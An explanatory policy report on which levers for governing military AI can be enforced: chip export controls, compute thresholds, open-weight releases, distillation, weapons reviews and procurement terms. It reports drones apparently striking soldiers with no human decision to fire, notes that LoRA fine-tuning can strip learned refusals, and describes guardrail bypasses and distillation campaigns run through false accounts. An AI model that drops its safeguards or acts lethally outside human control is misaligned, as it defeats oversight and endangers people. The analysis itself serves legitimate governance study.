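# Which levers for governing military AI can be enforced: chips, computing power, deployment standards and procurement

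## What is being governed, and what makes a lever enforceable?

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to plan, prepare or conduct operations. It ranges from target recognition on a drone to software that advises a headquarters. Governments and companies can change how armed forces build or use it through levers, which are things they can grant, withhold or attach conditions to. A government can stop advanced chips from leaving the country, a defence ministry can keep a weapon out of service until it passes a test, and a company can write limits into the contract when it sells a model. Because finished software is easy to copy, much of the writing on the subject focuses on bottlenecks, which are inputs or approval steps that military AI requires and few actors control.

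### Three kinds of military AI

The smallest military AI models run on the weapon itself. Ukrainian firms sell them as standalone modules, which *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as compact chips with embedded software and sometimes a camera. The modules fit both small quadcopters and long-range strike drones, and they handle navigation, target recognition and the final approach. Their main attraction is that a small attack drone can still hit its target after the enemy jams the radio link and the pilot loses contact. According to the website Trench Art, Ukrainian units adopted AI guidance on a large scale for short-range quadcopters in 2025 and for medium-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

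These tools are narrow. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington think tank, judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target or retraining the model for unfamiliar surroundings. The tools are also widespread. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists AI-enabled drones and munitions in Russian, Iranian and Turkish service, including the Russian Lancet, which reportedly finds its own target and crashes into it.

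Another kind of military AI, the decision-support system, runs on servers and helps staff officers make sense of information. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, include the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta in this category. They examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted tools to forecast social unrest from news and social media, tools to support targeting, and in one case a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, so the documents are better evidence of what the PLA is trying out than of what it has in service. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*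 (2026) describes military AI elsewhere expanding from narrow image-recognition tools to systems that merge data, support targeting and help with planning. Not all of this software is large, but systems that include large language models need AI accelerators (chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend), which are mostly in data centres.

The PLA's requests also cover offensive and defensive cyber operations. Models for this work are hard to classify as military, since the same skill can find vulnerabilities in an enemy's network, a bank's or one's own. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that models with a strong grasp of computer systems might design sophisticated viruses that spread across the internet. In that case, the model would stay on its server and only the virus would travel to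 the target.

### Where a state can intervene

All three kinds depend on the same technical inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), and on people with the skill to combine them. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Running one copy of the trained model takes far less. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it needs perhaps a few dozen chips.

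Once the inputs are in place, a country's own defence ministry and armed forces control the remaining steps. The ministry buys the system on terms it can negotiate. It then applies any deployment standards it has, which are the tests, reviews and approvals required before use, including a legal weapons review. Commanders then field the system under rules about when and how to use it. A foreign government has no part in these steps, so if it wants to limit another country's military AI without that country's consent, it must work mostly through the inputs. This largely explains why debates about rivals' military AI turn so quickly to chips.

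### Who restricts whom

Enforcement takes place in one of four relationships:

- A state restricts a rival's military. In October 2022 the United States used export controls, rules that require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries, users or uses, to cut Chinese organisations off from the chips most relevant to AI.
- A state binds its own forces. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) explains, requires that autonomous weapons leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
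- Rival states limit each other by agreement. Scores of countries tried to move towards this at UN-backed talks in Geneva in November 2026, which, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, ended without a commitment to binding rules on autonomous weapons.
- A supplier restricts a military customer. The AI company Anthropic held to guardrails on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by treating it as a supply-chain risk, according to press reports that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* cites.

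The distinction matters because a lever that works in one relationship rarely works in another. The Pentagon can cancel a contract with an American drone maker but has no such power over the PLA's suppliers. Chip controls, by contrast, are better suited to restraining foreign militaries. Washington could also ration chips to its own forces, but it has no obvious reason to do so.

### The test for a lever

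A rule is enforceable when someone can see breaches, can stop or punish them, and has reason to do so. Applied to military AI, that comes down to four questions:

1. Can anyone see a breach?
2. Can someone stop it before the harm, and not only penalise it afterwards?
3. Does that actor have reason to act?
4. Does the lever reach the military use that matters?

Most regulation doesn't emphasise preventing breaches, so the emphasis on it here needs some defence. Sastry and colleagues observe that policymakers have often preferred to impose a fine or a tax after the damage is done. They argue that controls in advance should be reserved for harms too large for anyone to compensate, among which they count many risks to national security. Much of military AI belongs in this class. Punishment still has some force inside an army, where an officer who breaks a rule may face a court martial, but it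 has very little against a rival state in the middle of a war.

The actor best placed to stop a breach often gains from it, which makes the question about motive easy to skip. For example, a ministry that wants better drones also approves them. Sastry and colleagues note that cloud companies similarly have a profit motive to grant too much access to their computers. Reach is a separate question, because a control can work as designed on large training runs without affecting the module on the drone. A lever needs good answers to all four questions to be enforceable.

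### What the properties of compute settle

Compute looks like the most promising input to control. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) give a shorter version of the argument in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, where they treat the supply chain as strengthening the other properties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still bases the case for controlling hardware on properties that distinguish compute from data, algorithms and trained models.

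Large clusters of chips are detectable because of their size. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. A site like that needs permits, a power supply and a very large building, and it can usually be found by satellite. Chips are also excludable, meaning that one actor can keep another from using them. Two users cannot use the same chip at the same moment, and whoever holds it can cut off access, if necessary by unplugging it. No one can withdraw published data and algorithms in this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Finally, compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed, so lawmakers can set numerical thresholds. The EU's AI Act, for example, attaches obligations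 to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Few industries have a supply chain as concentrated as that of advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

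Sastry and colleagues scored compute against the alternatives as follows. The scores are the authors' judgements and not measurements.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

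Trained models are hard to detect and count, but only a few companies make the best ones. Any bargaining power a supplier has over a military customer comes from having so few competitors.

These properties do well on the first two of the four questions, though less well than the table suggests. Detectability helps an outsider find a data centre, but Sastry and colleagues concede that this is not enough to identify the models running there, that most data centres also host ordinary workloads, and that a determined state could build underground at extra cost. An outsider may therefore see that a rival is assembling a great deal of compute and still not know whether the rival is using it for targeting or for weather forecasts. Quantifiability helps to define a breach, but only once someone has gained access to the site or its records by other means.

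Whether a lever can work by prevention depends largely on excludability and concentration. A government that controls one narrow step in the supply chain can withhold chips before anyone trains a model on them. But if whoever possesses a chip decides who may use it, that power passes to the recipient on delivery, and the PLA can exclude others from the chips in its own data centres.

The four properties do not cover motive. Concentration shows how few actors would need to cooperate but not whether they want to, and chipmakers were among the sharpest critics of the American export controls.

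The larger gap is in what compute controls can reach. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this in their introduction, naming specialised military AI as a small-scale use of compute that probably needs other approaches. Their civilian comparison is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. A drone module that only has to recognise a tank may well need even less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that military systems also often run cut off from outside networks, which makes remote checks on hardware hard to carry out. The same paper accepts that much of the world's compute will lie outside any hardware regime for some time, but argues that governing new chips is enough because the ungoverned share will shrink as old chips are replaced. That is a reasonable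 answer for large data centres over a decade or so, but it helps much less with a module that runs on a cheap chip.

### A trial case: a human in the decision to fire

Ukraine has a rule that, roughly, a drone may not attack unless a human has decided to fire, and someone has apparently broken it. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. As Small Wars Journal retells it, around mid-2024 a swarm of ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers with no human input in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the story.

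If it is true, the public did not learn of the breach for about two years, and then only because an insider talked. Drones that fly without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. Watching the attack would not have helped much either, because an autonomous weapon can look and behave exactly like one under human control. Sastry and colleagues mention this in a footnote as a standing problem for any agreement on such weapons.

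It is unclear what would count as a breach. Small Wars Journal describes the Ukrainian rule as a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which, read literally, would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units now use every day. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. It is also unclear how much human involvement would make a strike compliant. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the drones in the test as set to destroy anything in a given area, and presumably a person chose the area. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports on a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target using a map that a human had drawn. A lenient reading could find a human decision in both cases. Simmons-Edler and colleagues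 add that some munitions shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission, so the same weapon may comply on one mission and not on another.

Prevention is more promising, at least for a state that binds its own forces. A ministry can refuse to buy a drone with a fully autonomous mode, or require the maker to lock that mode. But a software update can add the mode a week after the drone is fielded. The module that lets a drone keep operating under jamming also already contains much of what it needs to attack without supervision.

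The rule looks weakest in the motive armies have to keep it. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely, and according to Tom's Hardware, Ukrainian officials were already discussing with defence companies how to loosen the ban. However, one academic who commented on the 2024 test concluded that it must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is better for military effectiveness, in which case an army would keep the rule out of self-interest. One unconfirmed test is weak support for that conclusion, and the pressure from jamming will persist.

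The rule covers most of the use that matters because it applies to the moment of attack, whatever chip or model the drone carries. It does not cover the earlier influence of decision-support software, which, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues note, can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets drawn up by a machine satisfies the rule.

All of this concerns a state and its own forces, where the rule is most likely to be enforced. Enforcement between rivals has hardly begun. The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final text, and the parties settled for a promise to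 "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Even if Russia had accepted the word, Ukraine would still have had no reliable way to tell whether a human was controlling a Lancet drone.

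## Why are controls on software and models weak, and how do writers argue from there to bottlenecks?

A trained model is easy to copy because it is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, with some code to run it. What a government or company can do about a military user depends mostly on whether that user has the file or only sends requests to a server someone else runs.

### Open-weight models after release

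The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users run the model on their own machines, so the developer has no record of what they do with it. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a 2024 analysis by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA), concluded that American developers cannot determine when or how rival states use their weights for military research. Developers also cannot take the model back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that users can get past the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples.

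Fine-tuning takes little computing power because it can leave most of the model's weights unchanged. In a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the user freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a d × d weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 5,120 and r = 8, W holds about 26 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 82,000, or 0.3% as many. Models also learn through training to refuse to help with weapons, so the same method can remove that refusal.

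### ChatBIT and what came after it

The best-known military example is ChatBIT. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built it from Llama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta had introduced in early 2023. They wanted it for intelligence work with public sources and for dialogue on military subjects. Meta's licence expressly forbade military use, but Meta could not see or stop the retraining and had little prospect of punishing the PLA afterwards.

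The reported results for ChatBIT do not show that it would help in an operation or that any unit used it. Its developers reported that it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which mainly measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference text. In one of their examples, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. Other Chinese defence researchers were also still experimenting. A team at the state aircraft maker AVIC, for instance, used Llama 2 to choose radar-jamming settings in a simulation and raised its scores by roughly 25–31%. ChatBIT does show that a licence term does not bind a foreign army when the supplier cannot enforce it.

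The case is also out of date, because the PLA no longer needs an American model to start from. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September 2026, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026). Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A US ban on publishing weights might have delayed ChatBIT if it had been imposed in 2022, but a ban today would mostly push other users towards Chinese models and would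 hardly affect the PLA.

### What export law covers

Governments already license exports of military software. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (without China) that coordinates controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They found that whether the lists cover AI depends largely on two phrases. Software is controlled if a list names it, or if someone has "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technical information is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance.

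A basic learning algorithm rarely meets these tests because it has too many other uses. Training data comes closer to meeting them when people select and label it for a particular purpose. A set of thermal images sorted by type of tank would be a fairly strong candidate for control, and so would a recognition model that an arms maker trained on it. SIPRI observes that many arms producers commission their own data, which makes such cases easier to classify. A general-purpose language model is much harder to control this way, even if a headquarters uses it to draw up target lists. In principle, software controls therefore cover the specialised module on a drone better than the large model on a server, while chip controls do the reverse.

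Officials rarely see the transfer because a model crosses a border as data, and proving a violation can take an audit with digital forensics. Some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. Multilateral catch-all rules, which cover unlisted items bound for particular uses, apply only to weapons of mass destruction and to military use in countries under a UN arms embargo. China and Russia are not under such an embargo, and either could veto one. National rules can go further, as American ones do.

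The widest gap is the exemption for anything in the public domain. It creates an odd incentive, because a company may need a licence to email a sensitive model to one foreign customer but not to post the same file for everyone. Even the most restrictive US policy, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, kept the exemption. It would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but not those of open ones. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and has now formally repealed it, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the government's voluntary review of new frontier models also exempts American open-weight models. A licensing scheme for publication would also face a constitutional question, because it is unclear whether weights are speech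 (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

SIPRI suggests that states specify which military uses should trigger controls (fully autonomous weapons, for example), publish guidance on the two phrases, add sensitive AI systems to the lists and widen the rules on military end use. These changes would help an honest exporter who does not know whether to apply for a licence. They would do much less to stop a dishonest exporter, and nothing to control a file that is already public.

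Export rules fit a model's outputs even less well. Someone who cannot get the weights can still ask a hosted model for missile guidance code, and under US law the answer can be controlled information whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions, without trying to defeat their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled defence data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is a proof of concept.

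Export rules are hard to apply to hosted models because officials designed them for single transfers of fixed information between known parties. An exporter with a blueprint can ask an expert to spend hours classifying it and can look up the buyer. A hosted model answers at once, and its users can lie about who and where they are, although the same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be illegal for a Russian in Russia. The exemption for published information may not apply, because a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Just Security argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that deploys the model, which could then be liable even when a user tricks it. But no company can classify every answer as it appears, and refusing everything doubtful would make its product far less useful to ordinary engineers.

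### Models that stay on the company's servers

Even so, a company that serves a closed model over the internet can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, which the publisher of an open model cannot do. It can also write a usage policy, though enforcing one against an army that is its customer is harder. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several groups of state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It said this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. The hackers' choice of closed models also suggests that rivals will sometimes accept the risk of being watched to use a better model.

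The US government can cut off access to AI models that are already in use, as it showed in June 2026. According to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. According to press reports, officials had heard that researchers could bypass the guardrails and get the models to find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working exploits. The department also cited, as one of its legal grounds, the risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos on 26 June and ended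 the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Nobody can apply this kind of prevention to published weights. It was also blunt, because the government ended up cutting off every customer in the world to keep a few foreign intelligence services away from two models, which is hard to sustain. The legal basis was uncertain too. Mayer Brown notes that the department's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls, and that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department authority over such access. One customer had already sued. Reliable identity checks and a clear statute would make the lever much better, but neither was in place in June.

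### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of what a closed model does without obtaining its weights, through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is common and often legitimate, and the dispute is about developers who collect the answers through false accounts and against the teacher company's terms.

In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used more than 24,000 false accounts to collect answers from its model Claude in more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns against their models.

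In September, three American security agencies extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses the six firms of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It also asserts that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

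That assertion goes further than the public evidence. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a given campaign improves a model. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet OpenAI and Anthropic did not release these until August and September 2025. The Chinese embassy had called a similar White House charge in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Still, three developers reported the same pattern, so it is hard to doubt that large campaigns took place, although how much they contributed remains an open question.

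White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But the remaining gap is narrow. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that in July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. When a distiller publishes its weights, the PLA can download some of the capabilities that an American company had kept on its servers, possibly without the original safeguards.

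The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers and share their findings with one another. These measures make copying harder. Just Security calls private defences triage because a distiller who gets caught loses little more than an account. It proposes trade restrictions, followed by financial sanctions if necessary. Sanctions would at least give distillers a reason to stop, although China could retaliate with its own controls on critical minerals.

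### The bottleneck argument

From these weaknesses many writers conclude that governments should control something else. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can contain software once it is out.
2. Military AI also depends on physical inputs, above all chips, and on institutional approvals, such as tests and contracts.
3. Few actors control those inputs and approvals.
4. Governance should therefore aim at them.

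Writers usually start with *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020) by Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University. It describes machine learning as algorithms that learn from data and run on computing power, and sorts policymakers' options by these three parts. This makes it easy to ask which part a government can withhold. After President Biden's executive order on AI in late 2023, CEPA, a Washington think tank, asked how the United States could restrict the movement of software at all, and reported early signs that officials would base the limits on computing power. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues explained why computing power is easier to govern than the other inputs.

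Later versions of this argument are more openly about rivalry with China. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, testified that China's lack of advanced semiconductors was the "central bottleneck" that kept it from overtaking the United States in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that although developers lose control of models when they publish the weights, export controls can still work if they target the right bottlenecks.

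Almost all of this is about chips. Approvals were brought into the discussion separately, by people who wanted states to bind their own forces. One argument can reasonably include both, but they apply to different relationships and do not support each other.

### Do the premises hold?

The claim that nobody can contain software is true of published weights but too strong for hosted models, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Distillation shortens the lead of a country that keeps its best models closed, but still leaves it some months ahead. That lead could matter a great deal in cyber operations, because a new model may find vulnerabilities that defenders have not yet fixed, but last year's model may be good enough for summarising reports at a headquarters.

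The first two steps of the argument are in tension. Military AI depends on physical inputs, since every model runs on some chip. But the more freely good weights circulate, the less compute an army needs, because it can download a finished model and skip the expensive training. In 2024, NTIA warned that open weights could let rival states avoid the hardware investments that American controls were meant to obstruct. The army still needs compute to adapt and run the model, although a small model on a drone needs little. It depends even less on approvals, because its own government requires the tests and can waive them in wartime.

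Few actors control the top of the supply chain for advanced chips, but more are involved further down. The Chatham House comment *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes chip smuggling as reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets for China. In each country, a single body usually controls weapons approvals, but that body is the defence ministry, which also wants the weapons.

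Even if every premise held, the conclusion would need more support. Weak software controls do not make hardware controls adequate, and for some uses both may fail. Having only a few controllers also does not guarantee that they will act. Chatham House points out that President Trump scrapped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed controls on some advanced chips while Congress was trying to tighten them. The argument is more convincing as a comparison. Washington can do more to slow a rival's work on large models by withholding chips than by licensing weights that Chinese companies already give away. That comparison is useful, but it covers only one of the four relationships and only some kinds of military AI.

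### The case for layers

Chatham House rejects the search for one decisive bottleneck because, it argues, any single point of control will be circumvented. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite limited access to chips by managing memory better and training on synthetic data (text generated by models). American agencies say, however, that DeepSeek obtained this data by distilling American models. If so, the company got round the chip controls partly through a gap in software controls, which if anything strengthens the case for guarding both.

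But a control can be worth having even if some people get around it. A Just Security article that is otherwise critical of the bottleneck strategy accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays. Chatham House also accepts that chip controls seem to have reduced the compute available to Chinese companies. The disagreement is largely about what controls are for, since some of their defenders may want only the delay that controls can provide.

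The alternative combines thresholds on the compute used to train powerful models, limits on which queries users may run and at what scale, and checks on who gets access to frontier systems through the cloud. Chatham House argues that evading all three at once is much harder than evading one or two, provided that allies coordinate, since circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between national regimes. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* places even more weight on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring, and argues that hardware denial is overrated.

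How much the layers add depends on whether a rival must get past each one separately. If each of the three independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in eight would succeed. Distillation works roughly this way, because a company has to acquire accounts, hide its identity and send millions of queries without detection. But a PLA unit that downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own servers avoids all three layers at once, because it sends no queries to an American company, rents no American cloud and uses a model that someone else has already trained.

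Controls could also cover open weights themselves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions over Chinese models are "on the table", and Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions on open models. An earlier Just Security article argued that export controls on such models would destroy open access without effectively reducing foreign risks. That seems right for military use, because sanctions could drive Chinese models out of American companies, but the PLA would keep its copies. An outside government could then restrict only the hardware that runs them.

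## How much computing power does military AI need?

Restricting hardware affects a rival's military use of AI only if that use needs hardware the rival cannot easily get elsewhere. Training a model uses compute once, while running it uses more with every added user or drone. American policy has focused mostly on training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but critics of compute-based rules still use its threshold as their main example.

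### The argument against counting training compute

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that training compute is a poor proxy for how easily someone can turn AI into a weapon. The mirage is the belief that the danger grows with the compute used to train large language models (LLMs). They trace this belief to research showing that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and compute. Compute was also easy to count and license, and officials who had seen it as a bottleneck for advanced research gradually came to treat it as a measure of danger too. The 2023 order cited cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as its reasons, but its reporting rule depended on the size of the training run, not on what the model could do.

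Gupta and Reddie think this has made policy unstable. The US government never defined the weaponisation it wanted to prevent, so debates about the controls turned into bargaining over industry. When the Commerce Department announced in 2025 that it was ending the AI Diffusion Rule, it cited burdens on American companies and harm to diplomacy. That December, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. With a clear definition, officials might have had to explain which military uses the sales would help, but an administration that wanted the sales could still have approved them.

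Their other objection is that an army can build a useful weapon while staying far below the threshold. They cite two large models, Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which Chinese companies trained on chips that complied with American export rules. The evidence on small models, which matters more here, comes from Ukraine and from a Chinese collection of ship photographs.

### Small models in Ukraine

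According to Gupta and Reddie, Ukraine is deploying models that have millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest LLMs, and run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and other machines. They put the Orin's computing power at roughly a fourteenth of that of an H200, an Nvidia data-center chip. That ratio fits the fastest Orin board, and the cheapest boards are several times slower.

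Their source, CSIS, supports the general point better than the detail. Its example of a drone using an Orin board is the Vector, a reconnaissance drone whose target-recognition software was still in development in early 2025. For attack drones, it refers more generally to small, inexpensive chips. CSIS also gives a reason to prefer small models even where compute is available. The defence ministry team that analyses drone footage found that several models, each specialised in one kind of footage, could be much more accurate than a single comprehensive model.

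CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, although the drones often come down near a target rather than on a chosen point. One Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine's armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones they bought in 2025, or about a million.

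### The Zhousidun dataset

In August 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found a dataset called Zhousidun on a public image-sharing website. The name means "Zeus's shield", a Chinese term for the US Navy's Aegis combat system. The dataset contains 608 photographs and satellite images of American and allied warships, with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, 2024) trained YOLOv8, a widely used open-source object detector, on these images to test how useful the dataset would be to a military.

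The detector scored 0.93 out of 1 on the dataset's own test images for mean average precision, a measure that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Its score fell to 0.45 when the researchers tested it on computer-generated views of a destroyer at sea. It found 26% of the components, though 87% of its detections were correct. It found 18% from angles like a satellite's. The researchers thought it unlikely that any military would field a model this poor.

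Gupta and Reddie now describe Zhousidun as a dataset made to train a model that targets these ships. They were more cautious in the 2024 paper they wrote with four colleagues. The account name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but the maker could have been a navy scientist, an academic or a student hoping to impress employers. Zhousidun is therefore weak evidence of a Chinese weapon, but better evidence of what such a weapon would require. The detector did badly because the images were few and unrealistic, which more chips alone would not have fixed. The researchers expected that a small number of real drone images, with modern training methods, could make it powerful.

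### What it takes to train a detector

A rough calculation shows how little compute a developer with better images would need. Suppose the detector takes 80 billion operations to process one image, as a mid-sized YOLOv8 model does. The developer has 118,000 labelled images, about as many as the training part of COCO, a standard public collection, and runs through all of them 300 times. Training costs about three times as much per image as simply running the model, because the computer must also work out how to correct each weight. The total is:

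8 × 10¹⁰ operations × 3 × 118,000 images × 300 passes ≈ 8.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

This is roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one ten-millionth of the 10²⁶ threshold. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 30% of that. At that rate, one H100 would finish in about eight hours, or in a day at 10%. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at the 30% rate would take about 10,000 H100s running for a year.

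Real projects use more computing power because developers try many versions. But even if the model were twice as large and the developer used ten times as many images and trained a hundred versions, the total would be only about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 6,000 times below the threshold. If a government lowered the threshold enough to cover this project, it would also cover a great deal of harmless civilian work.

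Running the detector also takes little computing power. Processing video at 30 frames a second requires 2.4 trillion operations a second, less than 1% of what the H100 delivers in this example. A small board on a drone can do that. Compute is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but these figures don't show whether the detector would be accurate enough for combat, which depends largely on the images.

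### Testing for effects

Gupta and Reddie would replace the compute threshold with a definition based only on effects and use. An AI system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in a conflict. It would also count if it could do these things immediately, whatever its developer intended, or if it greatly reduced the skill, time or resources needed to do them. They base this on the law of armed conflict, which judges a weapon by its effects and use as well as by what it is made of.

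To protect civilian research, they exclude systems that would need substantial retraining before military use, such as a crop-monitoring model that someone would have to adapt to find military targets. The detector calculation suggests that this exclusion is weak. Retraining a vision model can take hours once the images exist, so in practice the exclusion depends on who has the images. "Decisive advantage" is also a broad term, and they apply it to some logistics and intelligence software.

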